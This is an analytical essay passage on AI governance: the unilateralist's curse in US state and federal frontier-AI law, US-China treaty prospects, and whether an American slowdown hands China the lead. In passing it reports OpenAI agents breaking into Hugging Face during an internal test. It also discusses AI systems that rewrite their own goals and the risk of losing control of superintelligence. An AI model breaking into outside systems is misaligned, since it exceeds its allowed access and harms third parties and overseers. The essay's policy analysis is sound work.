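Federal policy in the United States fits the thesis well. Britain fits too, though it worried about losing companies to an ally. But the retreat from regulation was far from universal. Europe kept the duties it places on frontier developers, and China's premier was calling for faster regulation in June 2026. In the United States, the retreat also met strong resistance from the Senate and the states.

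Some people may also use the race to justify positions they hold for other reasons. Abiri thinks the Regulation Sacrifice survives because it suits companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple story. Outsiders can't tell how much of the White House's opposition to state laws comes from fear of China and how much from dislike of regulation. The difference would matter if China agreed to stop, because that would remove the fear but not the dislike.

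### The states that went ahead

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier laws despite the pressure. California's came a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security by covering only the largest models. The law he signed requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation.

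The legislature's original version of New York's RAISE Act, from June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated away the ban and the larger fines. The final law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report any incident within 72 hours of establishing that it happened. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

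Both states therefore dropped the provisions that could have stopped a release and kept the disclosure requirements. The two laws still show that some governments will regulate while others hold back. California did so even though it hosts several of the leading developers and had more to lose than any other state.

### The case for overriding state laws

Supporters of pre-emption are worried about unilateral action too. A single state's law can bind almost every large developer in the country, because none of them wants to give up its customers there or maintain different safety rules for each state. The other forty-nine states have no vote on that law. Trump wrote in his order that state laws "sometimes impermissibly regulate beyond State borders". If a strict law does more harm than good, the state that most overestimates its benefits may set the rule for the whole country.

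The formula for the curse applies unchanged to state laws. Suppose a law would do harm equal to twice the typical error in a state's estimate of its value, so that V* is −2 and any one state would wrongly pass it only 2% of the time. If all fifty states could bind the national industry, the chance that at least one would pass the law would be 68%. Probably only a few large states can, and with four the chance is 9%. The worry is therefore reasonable, but the risk depends on how many states have a market that developers can't leave.

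In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argued in December that some states require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so. He said the burden falls hardest on small firms, which may withdraw from some states altogether. By CCIA's count, states introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131.

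But that count covers AI laws of every kind, and the frontier laws exempt small firms from their main duties. A bad state law is easier to correct than a bad release, because a court can strike it down and Congress can override it.

A single federal law would replace many judgments with one, which is the theory's remedy for groups in which each member can do harm alone. But such a law is hard to pass because the House, the Senate and the president must all agree. If the law is worth +1 and each of the three judges it honestly and separately, it fails 40% of the time. Overriding state rules before Congress has passed its own, as the 2025 moratorium would have done, risks removing the only rules in place.

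Much of the dispute is now about whether a federal law should be a ceiling or a floor for state rules. A ceiling would stop states from going further than Congress, so a mistake by Congress would affect every state. A floor would let states be stricter than Congress but not laxer, which doesn't address the worry about one overzealous state.

A June 2026 draft of the main bill would have pre-empted state AI laws for three years, according to the Roll Call headline *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the pre-emption. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of the idea at the December panel. In July the sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers developers of models above 10^26 operations and would require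 independent audits, which California does not. It would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency, audits and incident reporting.

Obernolte said the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and ensure that their country "remains the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would place more oversight on these companies than federal law ever had, in exchange for limits on the states, so the wish to stay ahead in the AI race doesn't always lead to weaker rules.

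After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, Trahan published a revised plan under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. She was also adding audits for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. She had not released the full text by the end of November, and nobody had settled who would decide whether a state law is "more protective".

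Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for developers that defy an emergency order. The Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July. Just before that, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, using an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill probably would not have covered that break-in, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that a company offers to others.

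### What a treaty would remove

Neither the United States nor China can bind the other's developers through its own laws. A treaty could bind developers in both countries, but only if both governments consent. Suppose five parties negotiate a ban on an initiative whose true value, V*, is −1, and the ban takes effect only if all five sign. Each party signs if its estimate of the initiative's value is below zero and refuses if its estimate is above zero.

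All five parties sign the treaty 42% of the time, and then nobody builds. In the other 58% of cases, at least one party refuses to sign because it thinks building is good, and then builds. The chance that somebody builds is the same under the unilateralist's curse alone. Without a treaty, fear of being beaten raises it to 96%.

A party that thinks the initiative harmful, and would have built only because it expected others to, can safely sign a treaty that binds nobody until everyone has signed. The treaty therefore removes the risk that comes from fear, but not the risk from a party that would build anyway, because that party won't sign. More fear between the parties would raise the 96% chance of building without the treaty but wouldn't change the 58% chance with it. With only two parties the treaty helps less, cutting the chance from 39% to 29%.

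| | Chance that at least one of five builds | Average number that build |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty, and no party fears being beaten | 58% | 0.8 |
| No treaty, and all fear being beaten | 96% | 2.3 |
| A treaty that needs all five signatures | 58% | 1.6 |

The last column shows what happens if a failed treaty reveals that somebody intends to build. The others then become more willing to build, and an average of 2.8 of the five do. When somebody builds without any negotiation, the average is about 2.4. A failed treaty can therefore be a little worse than not negotiating, although attempting one is better on average.

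These results depend on several assumptions, and some of them are generous:

- Each party can check that the others are complying. If each thought there was a 20% chance that a signatory would cheat, the chance that at least one party refused or cheated would be about 70%, even before each allowed for the others' suspicions.
- Everyone able to build is at the table. A sixth party outside the treaty would bring the fear back.
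- The parties care only about the common good. A government that expected to win the race might refuse a treaty that it thought good for the world.
- A party that refuses ignores the race its refusal will start. If it took that into account, a mildly optimistic one might sign after all.
- Nobody learns from the others. In practice negotiators share evidence, which shrinks their errors, and a party whose refusal matters only if the other four sign has a reason to doubt its own estimate.

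The last two suggest that a real treaty could do better than 58%, and the first three suggest that it could do worse. Compliance is probably the weakest point for AI because, in Chatham House's view, China can't accept outside access to weights and training.

### The United States and China

After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the U.S. and Chinese governments announced talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The name is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. China's State Council called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). Both governments said the aim was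 to exchange views on risks and benefits, and neither mentioned limits.

On November 11, the Russian state news agency Sputnik quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the US and China had launched an AI dialogue (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Neither step would be binding, but better tests could make both governments' estimates more accurate and so weaken the unilateralist's curse.

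There has been little follow-up. Trump and Xi met again in November at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this. The South China Morning Post noted that Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on AI at the summit.

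Chinese leaders have spoken openly about the danger. In June Premier Li Qiang told a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian that the risks of "losing control of technology" were increasingly prominent, and that the consequences would be serious if governance failed to keep pace (The Standard, *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*). Xi has urged the United Nations to take a leading role in AI regulation. China has rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI but no comprehensive AI law, though Beijing confirmed in May that it was speeding up work on one.

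When Amodei called for slower AI development in September, China's foreign ministry dismissed the proposals within days as fearmongering meant to preserve American supremacy, according to Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*. Amodei and Altman published further essays on November 30, and Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. He also proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before new AI capabilities are deployed.

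At a forum in Hong Kong on December 2, Gao Wen said that "development is paramount," the South China Morning Post reported the next day. Gao directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI. He opposed restrictions based on "one concern or another" and would limit only systems that can exceed their design or rewrite their own goals. He was not announcing government policy.

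Gao's exception may cover the systems that worry Amodei, so the two may disagree less than they seem to. But it is hard to know when a system qualifies for the exception. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the discussion, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they set for it. A rule that applies only after a system has rewritten its goals would come too late to prevent the harm.

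Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI development, rather than powerful people with vested interests, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. He offered civil aviation as a model because it combines strict safety rules with continuing innovation. But regulators must certify a new airliner before it carries passengers, and no American law on frontier AI requires comparable approval before release. His comparison would therefore support stricter rules than American developers now face.

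American officials who oppose rules mostly say that a rival will win, and a verified treaty could remove that reason. Gao's stated reason was that development is good in itself, which would still apply if every American company stopped. Trump has made a similar argument. He told the APEC summit that the technology was "almost completely good", though it needed watching, and VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". Public remarks are weak evidence of what either government would sign. But if these remarks are sincere, optimism about the technology could block a treaty even after each side had stopped fearing that the other would win.

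The incident channel needs much less agreement, and the Hong Kong panel supported it. Gong said the two countries should first align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which accidents each must report. The choice of definition matters because one like that in the Kill Switch bill would leave out the attack on Hugging Face.

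## The argument that slowing down hands the lead to China

A treaty can remove the fear of being beaten only if both the US and China sign it. Without one, Americans who want slower AI development have to answer the objection that China would keep going and take the lead. Opponents of state laws, federal rules and voluntary pauses have all used this objection. It is partly right, and how right it is depends on how long the slowdown lasts.

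### The argument in its supporters' words

Politicians usually state one part of the argument and leave their listeners to supply the rest. In full it has five premises:

1. China is racing to AGI. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, as Rendall and colleagues recount.
2. China would not slow down if the United States did. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September 2026 that a moratorium would cost the country its competitive edge, according to Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*.
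3. Finishing first brings a lasting advantage. Trump put it as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"
4. Coming second is worse than the risk of an unsafe first. Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* quotes Vice President Vance's worry that a pause for safety could leave Americans "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."
5. A lead buys time for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in June 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it to get safety right.

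The fifth premise addresses the obvious objection that racing is dangerous, and it lets people who fear AGI accept the argument. Amodei accepts much of the argument. He wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because beyond that, projects linked to the Communist Party would pull ahead.

Some people who use the argument would still oppose binding rules if China stopped. Johnson, for example, also said that AI companies can regulate themselves, which would be a separate reason to oppose such rules.

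### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues doubt the first premise. They see none of the secrecy and tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they think that China, at least in public, is not obviously talking or behaving as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first. They rely partly on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's chapter "The most dangerous fiction" (2026) and on "When the chips are down" (2026), a paper he wrote with three colleagues. He concludes in the chapter that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

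Some of those people probably believe the story. Others may be exaggerating the threat, and much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. Rendall and colleagues compare this with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in competitive policies exaggerated foreign dangers. The comparison is a good reason to distrust the people spreading the story, but it could still be true even if it started in Washington, and a secret Chinese project would leave few public traces.

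The clearest signs of Chinese ambition come from companies. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, decided AGI was a good bet after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022. A source told the newsletter that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that in June 2026 Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, told Elon Musk that China would have a model equal to Claude Mythos before the end of the year. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite in a footnote a 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

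The Chinese government's aims look different. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) describes a state-planned effort that favours a self-reliant chip industry, lower costs and AI in physical machines, where Brookings thinks China already leads. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, China is following a strategy that some observers call "fast follow". It would spend about ten years catching up in chips while keeping its models within a year or two of American ones, partly by smuggling chips and taking American advances.

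The evidence fits a China that is following the US closely better than one racing to build AGI first. That weakens the first premise less than it seems to, because a follower can still overtake a leader who stops. US policy hasn't been that of a country in a race either. In January 2026 the US approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had said that with a lead of six to nine months "every month counts", yet he pushed to loosen the limits on Nvidia's sales abroad, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

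### How far behind China is

The second premise is about what would happen in China after an American slowdown, which depends partly on how far behind China is now. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds about two months to the gap because Epoch AI dates models by public release, and American companies often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out.

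Other measurements differ, especially about the trend. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be eight months behind and said that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* warned that the centre probably has a political agenda, and pointed out that the Artificial Analysis index shows a steady gap. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, Britain's AI Security Institute found that the gap was narrowing, with the leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

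The most recent figures show the United States ahead. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* estimates that the American lead could grow to nine months, now that American officials have tightened the rules on renting chips abroad and American companies have made their models harder to copy. It reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. Some of that difference comes from a recent change in how Artificial Analysis calculates the index.

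These gaps are all backward-looking, meaning they measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes them from forward-looking gaps, which measure how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current position. The effect of a slowdown depends on the forward-looking gap, which has to be forecast. If American progress has recently sped up, as METR found at Anthropic, a Chinese laboratory could take much longer than seven months to repeat seven months of it.

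Because estimates of the gap vary, two officials may both read the evidence honestly and still disagree about slowing down. One who believes the gap is four months will feel unable to wait, while one who believes it is fourteen months will see room for a long pause. If either can veto a slowdown, the more alarmed official's view determines whether it happens.

### Why the gap is so small

The United States has far more computing power than China, so it is surprising that China is so close behind in AI. Part of the explanation is distillation, which Toner (2026), in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, defines as prompting one AI model for outputs that can be used to train another. Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts to distill its models through over 16 million exchanges. By September the company had counted more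 than 180 million messages from five Chinese firms in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has estimated how much this helps, and ChinaTalk sets out the steps:

- The leading American laboratories have access to about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad.
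- Judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power, that advantage alone should give a lead of about 13 months.
- Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, which leaves a gap of about 6.5, close to the seven that Epoch AI measured.

A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 13/4, or 3.25 months. For any ratio R of American to Chinese computing power, the lead from computing alone is then

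lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(R)

Distillation lets Chinese laboratories recover 6.5 months, as much as they would gain by quadrupling their chips. 80,000 Hours makes the same comparison.

ChinaTalk suspects that China gains somewhat more than 6.5 months by following the United States, because following helps in other ways too. It prefers the term "drafting", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding behind another. A laboratory that waits a few months can buy the same training data and practice environments for a fraction of the price. It can also read about proven techniques, and spies can steal secrets or model weights. Epoch AI's *Keeping Up with the GPTs* gives an example from biology: a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

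### What a slowdown would cost

Some of China's present speed comes from copying American models. If American laboratories stopped producing better models, Chinese ones would soon have nothing better to copy. People commonly expect that China would then pass the United States after about seven months, but that estimate depends on China keeping its present speed.

Suppose the United States gives up some months of progress, either by stopping for that long or by running at half speed for twice as long. If China's speed doesn't change, each month given up shortens the American lead by a month. But if copying always closes half of the gap that computing power alone would create, each month given up shortens the lead by only half a month. Giving up six months, for example, would cut the 13-month computing lead to seven, and the lead that remains after copying would fall from 6.5 months to 3.5.

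| American progress given up | Lead left if China keeps its present speed | Lead left if copying always closes half the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 3 months | 3.5 months | 5 months |
| 6 months | 0.5 months | 3.5 months |
| 9 months | None | 2 months |
| 12 months | None | 0.5 months |

Neither column assumes that Beijing chooses to slow down. In the last column, Chinese laboratories slow down only because they have less to learn from.

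The last column may overstate the American advantage. If the frontier stood still, Chinese laboratories would have longer to study the newest American models and might recover more than half the gap. They would then nearly catch up quite soon, but they can't overtake a model by copying it. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, seems to have reached the same conclusion. He banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models, and Chinese press reports paraphrased him as saying that distillation would let ByteDance keep closing the gap but hardly ever overtake, according to AI Under Heaven. The Information reported instead that ByteDance imposed the ban to avoid angering the White House. China would have to rely on its own chips to overtake the United States, which by these estimates would take about 13 months.

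ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. In one, the government limits inputs to development, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate AI research. Under the formula, American laboratories that gave up half their computing power would lose 3.25 months of their 13-month advantage. If copying still closed half of the remaining gap, their actual lead would fall from 6.5 months to about 4.9, or to about 3.3 if they gave up three-quarters of their computing power. ChinaTalk likewise concludes that such limits would remove a good part of the lead but probably not all of it.

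In the other kind of slowdown, American companies keep improving their models as fast as before but wait longer to release each one. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is an example. Chinese laboratories would get each model to copy later, so ChinaTalk expects the true gap to hold steady or even widen. But the best American model on public sale would be further behind the companies' newest work than it is now, so comparisons of public models would seem to show China catching up, and politicians would probably cite them.

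Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but giving up one year of progress would leave the United States at most half a month ahead of China, and giving up two would put China ahead unless it also stopped.

### What could overturn these estimates

Every step rests on thin evidence, and some of the possible errors would make a slowdown much more expensive.

The 16-fold ratio may be too high. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of computing capacity at 77% and the Chinese share at 12%, a ratio of 6.4. By the formula, that gives a lead of only 8.7 months. The two ratios don't contradict each other, because RAND counted whole countries in May 2025 and IFP counted leading laboratories later, but the estimated lead depends heavily on which is used. China could also pool its chips. If 16 is the ratio between individual laboratories, and China merged four laboratories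 of equal size while American companies went on competing, the ratio would fall to four and the lead from computing to 6.5 months.

Distillation may also matter less than IFP thinks. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, writes from experience at a laboratory that distils other models. He says the copied data mostly gives a model its start, and the larger gains come later, when it learns by trial and reward on problems whose answers a computer can check. He also thinks Chinese experts could write equivalent data themselves, and that laboratories copy mainly because it is cheaper. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds the effect of the campaigns that Anthropic described "very mixed". If these doubts are right, something else, perhaps better use of its chips, must explain why China is only seven months behind, and an American slowdown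 would not take that advantage away.

ChinaTalk finds this unlikely, because laboratories with more computing power can run more experiments and so should find more improvements. Experiments show that copying can work well. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. But matching a frontier model takes far more data.

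American companies may be ending the copying anyway. Anthropic says its new defences, which include hiding its models' full reasoning, have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI reports that testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round the defences. Customers who use Claude to write software can also still see each file it edits and each test it runs, so Chinese laboratories can learn from those steps. If the defences hold, the gap should widen toward 13 months even without a slowdown, which would leave more room for one.

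China also depends on American hardware. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027, through legal sales, smuggling and mainly renting abroad. When Malaysia began requiring export permits, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecast that China couldn't make its own chips quickly enough to matter by 2027. This dependence doesn't protect a lead through a slowdown of five or ten years, because China might have its own chips by then.

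Automated research could make these estimates wrong. They convert computing power into months at a rate taken from the past, when people did most of the research. If AI systems now speed up the development of their successors, a country that restricted their use while its rival didn't could fall behind faster each month. This is the best reason to distrust the table, though nobody knows how large the effect would be.

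Finally, Beijing might slow down for its own reasons. The hacking ability of Claude Mythos led the White House into what ChinaTalk quotes as a "de facto" system of approving frontier models before release. A Chinese model that can hack as well will raise the same fear in Beijing, and ChinaTalk asks whether Xi will then license such models, lock them down or allow their release. Some public statements by Chinese officials suggest that Beijing would restrict them, and others suggest that it wouldn't.

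### Whether finishing first brings a lasting advantage

If AGI speeds up its own improvement, a lead of a few months could become decisive. Rendall and colleagues cite the forecast that a century of technological progress in a decade seems likely without an agreement to slow down. Some analysts fear that a superintelligence could neutralise an enemy's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building an impenetrable missile defence.

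Others expect the advantage to be temporary. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat such attempts, even by a superintelligence, and some think spies would soon steal the secrets. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points to the market for current models, where no laboratory has kept a lasting lead. In usage data from Cursor, a coding tool, the top model changed nearly every month in 2025. This is some evidence about competition in chatbots and coding assistants, but very little about a system that can do the research for its own successor.

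The premise that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest also creates a problem for those who hold it, because it gives a rival a strong reason to attack before that country finishes. Rendall and colleagues think a preventive war is unlikely while policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction, and neither nuclear power would lightly bomb the other's data centres. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think the danger would rise if one side could see the other's AI improving itself explosively. War could also start over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

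This is one reason Katzke and Futerman, in "The Manhattan trap", call a race to superintelligence self-defeating, because a greater prize makes the race more dangerous. Their argument is strongest if the winner would gain total domination. It is weaker if the winner would gain only lasting commercial and military advantages, which are worth having but not worth a nuclear war to prevent. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, seemed to have something like this smaller prize in mind when he warned that a country that fell behind on AI would fall behind "economically, militarily, scientifically, educationally".

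### Whether second place is worse than an unsafe first

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, stated the fourth premise most openly when he wrote that the risks of not moving fast enough "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An imperfectly aligned AI doesn't quite pursue the goals people intend. Hegseth was ordering the armed forces to adopt AI, so he may not have had superintelligence in mind. If a superintelligence were imperfectly aligned, people could lose control for good.

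Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues call this fear reasonable, since such a system could aid surveillance and manipulation, but add that an American monopoly could also help a dictator in the United States. They also point out that the AI itself could win the race. If nobody can control a superintelligence, it matters little whose laboratory built it. The LessWrong post *China won't win the AI race* describes such a race as competing for "the privilege of killing everyone".

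How much racing changes each risk should determine whether to race, but people on both sides tend to argue about how bad the outcomes are instead. Suppose racing cuts the chance that China finishes first from 50% to 30% and raises the chance of losing control of AI from 10% to 15%. Because racing lowers one risk by 20 points and raises the other by 5, it is worthwhile only if a Chinese victory would be at least a quarter as bad as a loss of control. If racing raised the risk of losing control by just one point, a Chinese victory would need to be only a twentieth as bad.

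A person who thinks a Chinese victory would be terrible can still oppose the race if they think losing control of AI would be far worse and that haste makes it much more likely. Surveys offer little evidence about the effect of haste. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, but that figure doesn't show how much of the danger comes from speed.

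### What a lead is for

IFP and Anthropic both support the fifth premise. IFP recommends extending the American lead by tightening controls on chips and chip-making machines and acting against distillation, so that the country has more time and leverage to manage the risks of automated AI research. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI, and that because their position is already strong, their main task is to avoid squandering it.

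The argument makes sense, but a lead provides extra time only if the leader uses it up by slowing down. Anyone who accepts the argument should therefore be able to say how large a lead is enough and when to start using it. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, reports that she asked this of people in Washington who wanted a larger lead before slowing down, and none had a clear answer. She suspects that no lead will ever feel large enough, because the measured gap isn't really what worries people.

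Whenever benchmarks show China behind, she writes, people turn to something else that China has more of. She examines several of these supposed advantages:

- China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and spare power can't replace missing chips.
- Some prominent researchers have returned to China. Yet of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
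- People think surveillance gives China better data. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and recent gains come mostly from specialised training data, an industry in which China is still at an early stage.

Qian's argument is persuasive about the months a slowdown would last, which are her main concern. Electricity and talent could matter more over a decade.

Rendall and colleagues also object to the assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's plan, in which the United States would reach superintelligence first and then use its strength to oversee an international safety regime. The plan assumes that China would not attack beforehand, and that Washington could afterwards intimidate Beijing into accepting the regime or overthrow its government with acceptable losses. It also assumes that the American government would want such a regime, but Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration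 has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be properly aligned.

Countries could gain some of the safety of a slowdown, while giving up less, by sharing safety research. No country benefits when its rival loses control of an AI, so a country that learns how to prevent this has good reason to share the method. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In such cases one state acting alone could make everyone safer, the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. But some safety research also makes AI more capable, and a government that feared its rival would hesitate to share that part.

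### How the argument can make itself true

Suppose Chinese officials think it equally likely that the United States would race whatever China did and that it would stop if China stopped. Then an American leader announces that the country will never slow down. A government determined to race would say this nine times out of ten, but one willing to stop might also say it, perhaps half as often, to please voters or strengthen its negotiating position. The announcement should raise the officials' estimate of the chance that the United States will race regardless from 50% to 67%.

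Beijing now answers in kind, and American officials revise their view of China in the same way. If Washington then repeats itself and Beijing counts the repetition as new evidence, Beijing's estimate rises to 80%, even though Washington was mostly reacting to Beijing's own reply. Neither government has lied or learned anything about the other's laboratories. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story about a race takes hold, whether or not China is racing now.

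Many Chinese commentators hear American calls for restraint as part of the contest between the two countries. The state-run Global Times gathered several reactions in September, soon after Amodei's essay. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that Johnson's side wanted to preserve American supremacy and that the companies talked of slowing down to stop competitors from catching up. He said no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the warnings about runaway AI a face-saving excuse for firms whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming edge.

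In the essay, Amodei called for a slower pace, but he also asked Washington to tighten controls on chip exports and crack down on distillation by Chinese laboratories. His reasoning is coherent, since a larger lead would make it safer for American companies to slow down. From Beijing, though, a proposal to restrain both countries while cutting off China's supplies looks much like containment. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) had already objected in May that American companies were treating a widely accepted technique as theft and a threat to national security.

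Global Times chooses whom to quote, so the article by Qi is better evidence of what the Chinese state wants readers to think than of what its leaders believe. The article also cited a Stanford report that put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. The smallest estimates stay in circulation because they suit both Chinese state media, as a sign of success, and American opponents of regulation, as a sign of danger.

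Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, told the paper that Americans assume other countries "will do to them what they would do to others", though his colleagues were making a similar assumption about American companies.

### Which premises would have to be false

A short American slowdown makes sense even if the first four premises are true. China may be racing, may refuse to slow down, and may stand to gain a lasting and terrible advantage by finishing first, but the United States would still be ahead after giving up three months of progress. The case for a slowdown does require rejecting an extra assumption that people often slip in, that any slowdown loses the lead. The table suggests that this assumption is false for slowdowns of up to about six months, even if China's speed doesn't change. Since Epoch AI has recorded a gap as small as four months, a cautious government would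 keep any slowdown shorter than that.

For the United States to attempt a slowdown of a year or more on its own, however, at least one of the second, third and fourth premises would have to be false, and any one would be enough. Either China would also slow down, or finishing first would bring no lasting advantage, or finishing first with an unsafe system would be worse than finishing second. The second premise is the only one that American policy can easily change, because China's decision about whether to slow down depends partly on what it expects the United States to do.

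The first premise, that China is racing, gets the most attention but matters least here. Even if China is content to follow today, it could pass the United States during a two-year pause, so showing that China isn't racing would not by itself make a long slowdown safe. It would make a treaty easier, because a government that isn't racing gives up less by signing.

The fifth premise must be at least partly true. A slowdown is worthwhile only if people use the time to make AI safer, and a country that never slowed down would gain no time for safety from its lead, even if it kept that lead to the end.

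## What a single speaker can do to the public debate

Nobody needs permission to say that China is racing to AGI, or that AGI could kill everyone. In the theory of the unilateralist's curse, speech is an initiative like any other. If several people know something, any of them can make it public, and the rest can't make it secret again. Bostrom and colleagues open their paper with an imagined case in which scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne strain of the virus. Most of them think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon spread.

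### Secrets that several people hold

Journalists often face a milder version of the problem. Newsrooms may have the name of a murder suspect who hasn't been charged, news of a celebrity's suicide that could prompt copycats, or leaked government documents. The story comes out if even one outlet thinks the public interest outweighs the risk.

It is hard to silence one speaker when others can work out the same secret. In 1979 the US government won a preliminary court order blocking the *Progressive*'s hydrogen bomb article, then dropped the case after a Wisconsin newspaper printed similar information from another amateur researcher. Rotblat told only a few colleagues about the chain reaction, which was enough to start a bomb project. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to judge whether either disclosure was a mistake.

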